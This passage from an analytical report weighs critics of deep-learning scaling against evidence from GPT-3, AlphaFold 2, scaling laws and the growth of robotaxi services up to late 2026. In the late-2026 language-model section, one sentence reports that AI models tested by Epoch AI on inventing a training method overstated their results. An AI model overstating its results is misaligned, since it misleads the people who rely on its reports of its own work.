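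The arithmetic results bear most directly on Marcus's criticism that networks fail outside their training examples, as his own networks had with odd numbers. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80 per cent of three-digit additions. The team searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. But it got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right and about a tenth of five-digit ones. GPT-3 had gone well beyond its examples, and further than Marcus's networks had, but it had not reliably learned the rule for carrying, which works for numbers of any length.

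Brown and colleagues also asked people to tell real news articles from ones GPT-3 had written for the same headlines. About 80 Americans judged articles of around 200 words and were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 86 per cent for articles from a deliberately bad model.

The GPT-3 paper openly reported the model's weaknesses. In longer passages, GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge, and did little better than chance when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. It was trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. The researchers could not tell how much it was learning new tasks from the prompt and how much it was recognising tasks from its training. A bug in their filter had also left some test questions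 in the training data. They found that this had little effect on most tests, but marked two results as doubtful.

### AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested whether computers can predict the shapes from the amino acid sequence alone. Every two years, the organisers give out sequences whose structures laboratories have found but not yet published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the real structures. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, most of these proteins are harder to predict than a randomly chosen protein with a newly solved structure.

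The main score, GDT, measures how many amino acids a prediction puts in nearly the right place. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and count the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). The score is the average of the four percentages:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

A score of about 50 means that the overall shape is right, and one above 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory result.

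Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that progress had nearly stopped between the fifth and twelfth CASP contests (2002 to 2016). Some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. Then several groups adopted deep learning, and in 2018 the best scores on hard proteins rose from around 40 to over 60. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won that year. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins and, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), 87.0 in the hardest category. The contest's organisers reported in CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) that about two thirds of its predictions scored above 90.

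*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explained how AlphaFold 2 works. The program first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. A network of 48 blocks then passes information back and forth between a table of the related sequences and a second table describing each pair of amino acids. The second table has to be geometrically consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network updates the pairs in triangles. A final stage places every amino acid in space, and the program feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it.

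DeepMind trained all the stages of AlphaFold 2 together, using errors in the final structure to adjust every earlier stage. It used about 170,000 known protein structures as training data. The team also used a trained version to predict around 350,000 more, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new version on those and the known structures.

AlphaFold 2's results so surprised the assessors that one said its developers had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. To rule out cheating, Lupas's group entered a protein whose structure it had failed to work out for almost ten years, despite having the X-ray data. AlphaFold 2's prediction was good enough to let the group interpret its data and solve the structure. The program did not explain how proteins fold, move or change shape, and CASP had tested it only on single proteins.

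In May 2018 Piekniewski wrote, in the essay VentureBeat republished, that DeepMind had shown nothing breathtaking since its Go program AlphaGo Zero. The first AlphaFold won CASP later that year. The protein results are also a reason not to assume that a plateau will last. Scores had been nearly flat for 14 years before they rose sharply, while the plateau sceptics saw in Waymo's disengagement figures had lasted one year.

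AlphaFold 2 is much weaker evidence about scaling. DeepMind trained it for a few weeks on 128 processor cores, which the company called "a relatively modest amount of compute". The gain came largely from a design that built in knowledge of geometry and evolution. This fits Piekniewski's view that researchers had to keep working on the design of their networks. It also fits Marcus's preference for built-in knowledge better than Sutton's view that general methods eventually win. Protein prediction also has advantages over driving, since every answer gets a precise score and a wrong one hurts nobody.

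### Why the ImageNet comparison misled

Piekniewski's case against scaling rested on image classifiers. In November 2019 he compared OpenAI's chart of computing with a graph of accuracy on ImageNet. He estimated that the computing available to AI had grown about 10,000-fold since 2015, yet accuracy "had barely moved". He admitted that ImageNet accuracy was probably not the best measure of progress, but still found the contrast striking.

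One problem is that the two graphs describe different programs. The largest training runs on OpenAI's chart were for game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, and computing spent on Go does not improve a program that labels photographs. The chart also included machine translation. Piekniewski remarked in 2018 that translation networks used all the computing available, but he did not ask whether language might behave differently from images.

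Some of the progress was also harder to see because it was measured by accuracy. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the same proportional cut in errors adds less to the score as a network gets better. Suppose a classifier gets 20 per cent of pictures wrong, and each tenfold increase in computing removes a fifth of its remaining errors. Its error rate then falls from 20 per cent to 16, 12.8 and 10.2. Its accuracy rises by 4 points, then 3.2, then 2.6, so the graph flattens even though errors fall by the same proportion each time. Wrong labels lower the maximum score further. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier will score only about 95 per cent.

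Language models have more room to improve, and researchers measure them differently. The usual measure, called the loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token:

L = −(1/n) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A lower loss means better predictions. Predicting ordinary text well draws on grammar, facts, arithmetic and some sense of what people are likely to do, so a model can keep learning long after it has learned to spell.

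Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. The formula gives a loss of about 2.3 for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and 1.6 for one with GPT-3's 175 billion. This means the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from about one in ten to one in five. These figures are only illustrative, because the exact values depend on the training text and how it is split into tokens. But Brown and colleagues found that the loss followed the predicted curve almost exactly when they used about 100 times more computing than Kaplan's team had.

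The law also supports Piekniewski on one point. He had asked whether a network a thousand times larger was a thousand times as capable, and by this measure it is nowhere near that, since a thousandfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by about 41 per cent. The exponent for computing is even smaller, 0.050, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote of diminishing returns. The returns were small but predictable, so a company could estimate how much a larger model would reduce the loss before paying for it.

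Piekniewski was also right that computing needs data. With a very large model and D tokens of training text, the loss follows:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095, with D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10¹³

The text datasets Kaplan and colleagues used ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The formula puts the loss at about 4.0 for the smallest and 2.1 for the largest, however large the model is. A network's performance will therefore level off if the network keeps growing while its data stays the same, and ImageNet is a fixed collection of photographs. Piekniewski could have looked beyond simulated games for new examples, such as the text people had been putting on the web for decades. Radford and colleagues also cited a 2017 study, published the year before Piekniewski's essay, of how various deep learning models improved as their data and size increased.

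Kaplan's team advised companies to use most of any extra computing to train larger models. With ten times as much computing, they recommended a model about five times as large but only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says this advice led to large models such as GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens for each of its parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should instead grow at about the same rate. Their model of 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat one four times its size. This finding changed how companies divided their computing between model size and data, but the loss still fell as they used more computing.

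A lower loss matters mainly if it makes models more useful, which Kaplan and colleagues listed as an open question. GPT-3's results largely settled it. Average accuracy across 42 tests rose steadily with model size. On the LAMBADA benchmark, other researchers had noted that doubling the size of a recent model added only 1.5 points, and concluded that expanding hardware and data much further was "not the path forward". GPT-3, about ten times larger again, added 8 points without examples in the prompt and 18 with them.

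Some abilities appeared quite suddenly. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got two-digit sums right only about half the time and scored below 10 per cent on all the harder arithmetic. The full model, 13 times larger, nearly always got two-digit sums right and usually got three-digit ones right. The jump was so sharp partly because an answer counts only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time will get all three right about 12 per cent of the time, but one that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will get all three right about 73 per cent of the time. A model can therefore improve steadily while a score like this stays near zero, just as it can improve while its accuracy on ImageNet stays near the ceiling.

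These results did not prove that scaling would work for driving. Kaplan and colleagues had studied only language, and did not know which of their results would hold for images or video. Companies later began to use related models in cars, but in 2020 a sceptic could still reasonably doubt that more computing would get a car through a busy junction. The sceptic could no longer claim, however, that deep learning in general had stopped improving with scale.

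### Piekniewski and Marcus on the language models

OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it was worried about malicious uses, as *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained. In May 2019 Piekniewski mocked this. He accepted that the text looked reasonable, but doubted that anyone could use GPT-2 to produce fake news or spam, or "for anything beyond amusement". He added that until OpenAI released the model, it might as well have people typing the answers. By November the researcher Aaron Gokaslan had published a reproduction of the model, and OpenAI had released its own version. Piekniewski noted that the world had not ended, and wrote that GPT-2 "understands nothing of what it generates".

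His doubts about misuse held up fairly well for GPT-2. Brown and colleagues monitored forums on disinformation and computer fraud and found discussion of misusing language models after GPT-2's release, but no successful attempts. His estimate of the model's usefulness was also close to OpenAI's. But he judged GPT-2 as a finished product and paid little attention to the comparison between its four sizes, which was the best guide to what would come next. A year later, readers could hardly tell GPT-3's news articles from ones written by people.

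Piekniewski was even more scathing about OpenAI's business, calling the company "a total scam". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told an interviewer that the company had never had any revenue and did not know how it would get any, except by building a generally intelligent system and asking it. Altman's remarks gave investors good reason to be wary. At the end of November 2026, however, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December.

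Piekniewski also predicted that the cost of electricity would end scaling. Chips' energy efficiency was improving more slowly than before, so he expected a network that took millions of dollars of electricity to train to stay about that expensive. He was right to worry about cost, and Brown and colleagues also warned that models like GPT-3 were expensive to run, but he did not foresee how much companies would be willing to pay.

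One of Piekniewski's best objections in November 2019 concerned a robot hand that OpenAI had trained to solve a Rubik's cube. He credited Marcus with exposing how much help the hand had. A program written by people worked out the moves, and sensors inside the cube reported its position. The hand still failed most of the time, after what Piekniewski described as the equivalent of 12,000 years of training. The hand is a closer comparison with a self-driving car than GPT-2 is, because the hand and the car both have to act in the physical world. In 2019, deep learning was progressing much faster with text than with handling physical objects.

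Marcus tested GPT-2 himself and argued in a January 2020 essay that it wrote fluently without any stable idea of what it was writing about. In his examples, it miscounted objects or misstated where someone had left them. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a similar case against GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review. In one of their tests, a thirsty person drinks cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker is dead.

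These objections were sound, and OpenAI's researchers had reported some of the same weaknesses. Brown and colleagues agreed with the sceptics that predicting text alone would reach its limits, and suggested adding images, reinforcement learning and training on people's judgements. Developers later did all of these. Marcus's examples showed what the models could not do yet, but they were weak evidence that larger models would go on making the same mistakes, because GPT-3 made many fewer mistakes than GPT-2 with almost the same design. At a workshop held after GPT-3's release, several participants expected the improvement to continue in much larger models, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

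### Language models in late 2026

GPT-3 could not reliably add two four-digit numbers. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of copies of its language models wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). In October, as Retraction Watch reported that month, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Such models still have clear weaknesses. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two of these models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and both overstated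 their results.

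## From closures to robotaxi services, 2021 to 2026

Self-driving cars went through a slump while language models were improving. John Krafcik left Waymo in April 2021, six months after the company opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix. Two of his colleagues took over, so his departure by itself shows little about the technology, but more serious setbacks followed.

### The slump of 2022

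Oreskovic (2022) reported in October, in *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, that 14 recently listed self-driving technology companies had lost an average of 81 per cent of their market value since going public. Velodyne, a lidar maker in which Ford had bought a stake, was down 95 per cent, and Embark, which made software for self-driving trucks, was down 97 per cent. Technology shares in general fell that year, so these losses do not measure the quality of the companies' software. But Oreskovic also cited a Bloomberg Businessweek article arguing that the cars would stay stuck in testing until a breakthrough gave computers something like human reasoning. Piekniewski had been making much the same argument since 2016.

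Oreskovic thought the next thing to watch was whether a large technology or car company would give up. Later that month Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was supposed to supply Ford's driverless cars. In China, Pony.ai's chief executive, Peng Jun, told all staff in 2022 that the company's first goal was to "stay alive", according to *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Pony.ai reorganised its teams the next day. Its robotaxi revenue fell from $9.0 million in 2022 to $7.3 million in 2024, while its revenue from self-driving trucks rose from $22.4 million to $40.4 million.

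Meanwhile, investors were paying high prices for stakes in generative AI companies. The newsletter that carried Oreskovic's article also reported that Stability AI, which makes an image generator, had just raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. A day later Jasper, a writing-software company less than two years old, raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

Piekniewski had expected disappointment with cars to turn investors against AI as a whole, but they treated driving and generative AI as separate bets. Total corporate investment in AI did fall by 30 per cent in 2022, which a sceptic could have taken at the time as a sign that he was right. However, investors who had lost faith in deep learning would hardly have paid those prices for start-ups built on it.

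### The end of Cruise

GM's Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city, San Francisco. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over without detecting that she was underneath, and dragged her along the road. Brooks writes that Cruise was "not entirely forthcoming" about its safety problems. California suspended Cruise's permits and GM halted the service. In December 2024 GM closed the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition.

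The dragging was a failure of perception. Cruise's crashes may also have been more serious than other companies'. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged that 35 per cent of Cruise's reported crashes might have warranted a call to the police, compared with 18 to 19 per cent for the rest of the industry. Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

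The closure is weak evidence about deep learning for the same reason the Uber crash is. Waymo was driving the same streets with the same general kind of networks, and it kept growing. Competition from a working robotaxi service would also be an odd reason to give for leaving the business if the technology had reached a dead end.

### Waymo's growth

No single measure covers the whole period, so the table combines several. The city counts for 2020 to 2024 and the mileage come from Teoh and colleagues, who took the mileage from Waymo's own reports.

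| When | Cities | Miles with nobody at the wheel | Rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 (Phoenix) | 74,000 | – |
| 2022 | 2 (San Francisco added) | 70,000 in San Francisco | – |
| 2023 | 3 (Los Angeles added) | 140,000 in Los Angeles | – |
| 2024 | 3 | 39.4 million in the three cities | Under 5 million |
| 2025 | 5 (Austin and Atlanta added) | – | 15 million |
| February 2026 | 6 | – | Over 400,000 a week |
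| April to June 2026 | – | 50.7 million | – |
| September 2026 | 14 | – | About 357,000 a week in California |

The ride figures for 2025 and February 2026 come from Waymo, as quoted in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives the total of 14 cities after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. By late October the total was 15. A city counts from the day Waymo admits its first public riders, which can be well before everyone may ride. San Diego and Tampa, for example, opened to people from a waiting list in September and to anyone with the app on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

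Waymo does not publish the size of its local fleets. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports Bloomberg estimates for September 2026 that total at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest areas, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Brooks cites an estimate for August 2025 that totals about 1,840 cars in five cities, so the fleet had roughly doubled in a year.

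Waymo's growth has slowed in California, where it is best established. Its rides more than tripled in 2025, but its California rides in September 2026 were only 50 per cent above those in September 2025. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses these California figures, which come from the state's taxi regulator, the Public Utilities Commission. September was a record month with 1,528,823 rides, but the weekly rate was just 8 per cent above its previous peak in April.

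RAND's test of safety was 275 million miles without a death. Cruise would have taken about 330 years to drive that far at its 2019 pace. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and at that spring's average of 3.9 million miles a week, it covers RAND's distance in about 16 months. Collecting enough miles is no longer the obstacle, though passing the test also requires that nobody dies.

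### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Tesla started much later and is growing fast from a small base. In the week to 18 October 2026, its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a safety monitor on board. Waymo had averaged about 406,000 a week there in the spring, and Musk declared that the race "was never a real contest". Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Musk had compared Tesla's best week with a months-old Waymo average. Across all cities, Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week, a seventh of Waymo's weekly average.

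Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. In January, Brooks had thought Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of such a car. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists six other cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla offers rides in its ordinary Model Y. Its cars in the San Francisco area still have supervising drivers because of California's rules. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had passed that mark but did not specify whether the total includes supervised driving.

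Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) reported that the federal road-safety agency had just allowed it to commercially deploy cars without human controls. GM had asked for similar permission in January 2018. In November Zoox brought its cars to Atlanta but did not yet offer public rides there, according to CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*.

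China has several large services. Baidu's Apollo Go was in 30 cities by October 2026, though in some, such as London, it was only testing. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports from the company's results that its cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) autonomously in the third quarter. Waymo drove more than twice as far in the second quarter, and Baidu's figure may include cars with a safety driver.

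Pony.ai survived its bad years. Its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), put its fleet at 2,768 robotaxis, with a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. Robotaxi revenue was 165 per cent higher than a year before, and fare income was nearly five times as high. However, 虎嗅网's analysis found that 47 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months came from selling products, mainly finished robotaxis to partner companies. Those partners will order more only if their own services do well. Pony.ai's rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in over 60 cities across 13 countries by the end of July.

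### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Robotaxi companies have to report very minor contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police, so raw crash counts make robotaxis look worse than they are. To correct for this, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of each crash. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 separate incidents after duplicates were removed. They kept 736 after excluding incidents off public roads, those in which a person had been driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

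For each of these crashes, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did. They judged that 22 per cent of the crashes met or might have met this test.

The comparison group was every human driver in a police-reported crash in the same urban areas of Arizona, California and Texas in the same years. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways then, so the researchers left freeways out for the human drivers too. They compared the two rates:

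relative rate = (Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

The result was 0.32, so Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. The 40 per cent figure is evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis cause rear-end collisions by braking unexpectedly, which was a possible interpretation of Uber's record before 2018.

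The study's weak point is its judgement about what people would report. But for the true rates to be equal, the researchers would have had to overlook about two of every three reportable Waymo crashes, and they had counted doubtful cases against Waymo. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, so the study relies on figures Waymo supplied and gives no rate for other companies. The human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, so the study compares Waymo with average driving rather than careful driving. The study period ends before Waymo carried passengers on freeways or opened in most of its present cities. The reports include no deaths, so the study cannot settle how fatality rates compare. Researchers at Waymo have also compared only crashes with serious injuries or inflated airbags. People almost always report these crashes, but they are rare, so the samples are small.

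Newer figures are consistent with this. In California, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, counting even the slightest contact. That is 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 in the previous quarter. Pony.ai reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis in China costs about 40 per cent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 per cent in 2025. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so their prices are some evidence of safety, though premiums also depend on what the policy covers.

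Low rates do not rule out bad individual failures. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

### Freeways, empty miles and a power cut

Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began to return them at the end of July. Its rides in California dropped from about 330,000 a week in April to about 288,000 in July and August, then recovered in September. The timing suggests that the pause was one cause, although Hubbard calls this only a possibility. The pause shows that Waymo still works within limits that a human taxi driver does not have. Snow is another such limit. In January, Brooks noted that Waymo had promised nothing about cities with heavy snow. Waymo opened in Denver, which is one of those cities, in September.

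Nearly half of Waymo's driving now earns nothing. In the third quarter 47.9 per cent of its miles in California had no rider on board, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. Every paid mile has to cover the cost of the empty ones:

cost per passenger mile = cost per mile driven ÷ (1 − share of empty miles)

If the cost per mile driven stays the same, the change makes each passenger mile about 13 per cent more expensive. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or spread its fleet less efficiently while the freeways were only partly open. The added cost is temporary if it comes from preparing new areas, but an excess of cars is a more serious problem because a robotaxi company recovers the price of its cars only by keeping them busy.

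The service had its worst day on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco and stationary Waymo cars blocked junctions. Brooks reprints the company's explanation that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation from a person. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that staff fell behind. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over, and later changed the software to make them drive more decisively in a power cut.

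Remote assistance works as long as cars need it at different times. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's whole California fleet stopped for remote assistance about 1,760 times a day. If cars had asked for help at every dark traffic signal they met during the power cut, San Francisco alone would have produced four times that number of requests, most of them within hours. The cars asked only some of the time, and Waymo has not published the actual number. Brooks asks what would happen in an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail as well. The new software reduces requests during a power cut, but the cars still depend on reaching staff when many of them need help at once.

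### The losses

Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller businesses, in a division called Other Bets. In the third quarter of 2026, the division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Waymo cannot account for all of the division's results, but its revenue for the quarter cannot have been more than $372 million.

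Investors still seem willing to fund robotaxis. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, which is still below Morgan Stanley's 2018 estimate of $175 billion. In October it took out its first loan, for $5 billion.

The Chinese companies lose money too. Pony.ai had an operating loss of $68.7 million on revenue of $44.6 million in the third quarter, and 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026) describes Pony.ai and WeRide as expanding quickly at a loss. Pony.ai's newest cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now each bring in more than they cost to run, but not enough to also pay for research, head office and new cities.

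Piekniewski predicted in 2018 that a large Waymo service would run at a huge loss, and Brooks proposed that year that driverless taxis be judged by whether their owners made money. The taxis have not yet passed that test. But a loss during a rapid expansion is poor evidence about what the software can do, and the people lending Waymo $5 billion evidently expect it to earn the money back.

### The dispute over the word "driverless"

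Brooks argues that these cars do not drive themselves in the sense that companies promised. In 2018, he says, a self-driving car was one that needed no further instructions from anyone once it had a destination. Waymo, Zoox and Cruise all relied on remote assistance, in which the car contacts a person elsewhere who tells it what to do. A Level 4 car should not need a human to rescue it, so he thinks the services look like Level 4 from outside but are "somewhat less than that in reality".

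In November 2025, Brooks writes, a delivery truck stood outside his house on a steep street in San Francisco with a nine-foot load sticking out from its lift, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards the car until it backed away. It tried twice more, then waited, turned partly round, paused and drove off uphill. He infers that a person had finally told it where to go. He writes that a human driver would have understood at once that the truck was not going to move, and turned round.

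Waymo calls its rides "fully autonomous". In its account of the power cut, Waymo says the software drives and people confirm or advise. The SAE standard supports this use of the term because it separates remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes. Teoh and colleagues likewise define Level 4 by who does the driving. But the companies have not been consistent. In the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, Waymo described its empty cars as having no operator, while Cruise described its own as having a remote operator. The report form does not distinguish remote steering from remote advice.

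Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the frequency with which the cars need help "is believed to be every few miles", but better figures now exist. In California that summer, Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 205 miles. The count covers only stops, so it may leave out questions that staff answered while the car kept moving. Even so, the gap between the two figures is too wide to support the idea that people steer the cars from an office.

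In 2019 Waymo reported one disengagement every 13,219 miles, but that count covered only urgent takeovers, so the later figure does not mean that Waymo has got worse. A car that stops because it is unsure and waits for advice has already dealt with the immediate danger, so it would not have been counted in 2019.

When a pedestrian steps into the road, a person watching over a mobile connection cannot reliably brake in time, so the car has to detect the pedestrian and stop by itself. Uber's software failed to do this in 2018, but Waymo's cars now do it without a safety driver over millions of miles a week. People still help the cars with unusual situations when there is time. Sceptics were right that the long tail of rare situations would remain unsolved past the promised dates, but companies found a way to run a service before solving it.

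Brooks also expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the companies make a profit. Remote assistance alone is unlikely to decide it. The 161,824 stops in the third quarter came to about four per 100 rides. Even if each stop took ten minutes of a worker's time, that would average 24 seconds per ride, while a taxi driver works for the whole ride. His stronger evidence is the human work that the California figures leave out. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open, calls tow trucks for cars that are stuck, and has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its vehicles. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that work each ride requires.

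## How driving software changed after 2020, and whether deep learning made the difference

In the May 2018 essay that VentureBeat republished, Piekniewski doubted that "a single person on Earth" still believed end-to-end learning could solve driving. By December 2025 Tesla, Wayve and Waymo were all training their driving networks end to end, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Yet Waymo, which runs the largest service, still gives its cars lidar, detailed maps and a separate program that checks the network's plans. Waymo's growth could mean that deep learning became much better at driving, or that engineers found ways to rely on it less.

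### The AV2.0 proposal

In 2021, Hawke and colleagues at Wayve argued for starting again. They considered four reasons why driverless cars had not spread: regulation, the cost of the cars, the effort of engineering a safety-critical system, and "technical scalability", meaning the software's ability to cope quickly with new situations. They expected time and money to solve the first three, so they blamed the fourth. Waymo's later losses suggest that the paper dismissed costs too quickly.

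The paper called the existing design AV1.0. In such a car, engineers decide in advance what information the perception system passes to the planner, usually a list of labelled boxes, and the planner receives nothing else. The paper gave the example of a person walking a bicycle, whom a system with fixed categories may misclassify. Uber's software had failed in that situation. The paper argued that putting more learning into each stage would not help much as long as people designed what passed between the stages.

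AV2.0 would instead train one network to go from sensor data to the motion the car should make. Hawke and colleagues cited GPT-3 and game-playing programs as cases where learned systems had done better than hand-designed layers. Conventional control software would still make the car follow its path, and simple checks that engineers could read would guard against particular failures. The paper also listed seven unsolved problems, including how to get a network to estimate its own uncertainty and how to find out why it made a mistake. The paper was a research plan, and Wayve had not yet shown that it would work.

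### UniAD

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented UniAD, the best-known network of this kind. The paper won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and a 2026 survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, calls UniAD "a conceptual turning point". In their slides, UniAD's developers at Shanghai AI Laboratory grouped Nvidia's 2016 network with ALVINN, from the 1980s, as "vanilla" end-to-end systems, which are simple but hard to interpret. UniAD keeps recognisable stages but combines them in one network, so errors in the planned path can be used to correct every earlier stage.

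UniAD receives images from six cameras around the car and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It first combines the images into a grid of learned features that represents the scene from above. One module then tracks road users, a second finds lanes and crossings, a third forecasts where the road users will go, and a fourth predicts which parts of the grid will be occupied. The planner uses these results to produce a path for the next three seconds.

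The modules exchange "queries", which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. A query can carry partial information about an object, which a labelled box would leave out. Hu and colleagues describe cases in which the tracker missed an object or got its heading badly wrong, but the planned path was still reasonable. UniAD still failed, mainly in rare situations such as those with large trucks and trailers.

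Training took two steps. The team trained tracking and mapping together for six passes through the data, then all the modules for 20 more. This required people's labels for objects and lanes as well as recordings of driving. UniAD uses neither lidar nor a map prepared in advance, but one hand-written step remains after the network has proposed a path τ̂. A conventional optimiser looks for the path τ with the lowest cost:

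f(τ) = λ_coord × (distance from τ̂)² + λ_obs × (closeness to occupied places)

UniAD's optimiser weighs penalties in much the same way as Baidu's 2018 planner, but it only adjusts a learned plan. At three seconds ahead, it reduced the share of paths that ran into something from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent, but moved them slightly further from the path the human driver took.

The intermediate stages helped too. The average collision rate was 0.43 per cent for the full network and 0.77 per cent for a version that planned directly from the camera features. This supports keeping some structure inside an end-to-end system, unlike the lesson Nvidia drew in 2016.

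These are all open-loop results, meaning that the team compared UniAD's plans with recordings of human driving. UniAD's decisions could not change what happened next, so small errors could not build up as they do in a closed-loop test, on a road or in a simulator. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) pointed out that nobody had demonstrated UniAD in a closed-loop test.

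The open-loop test was also too easy. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists results on the same public dataset, nuScenes, for a very simple network that uses the car's own recent motion and no camera images. Its average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.66 for UniAD. A network could score well on this benchmark by continuing the car's recent motion, the same shortcut that Waymo's researchers had found in ChauffeurNet in 2018. UniAD was also slow, producing 1.8 plans a second, so a car at 50 km/h would travel nearly eight metres between plans.

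### Tesla's version 12 and Wayve's driver

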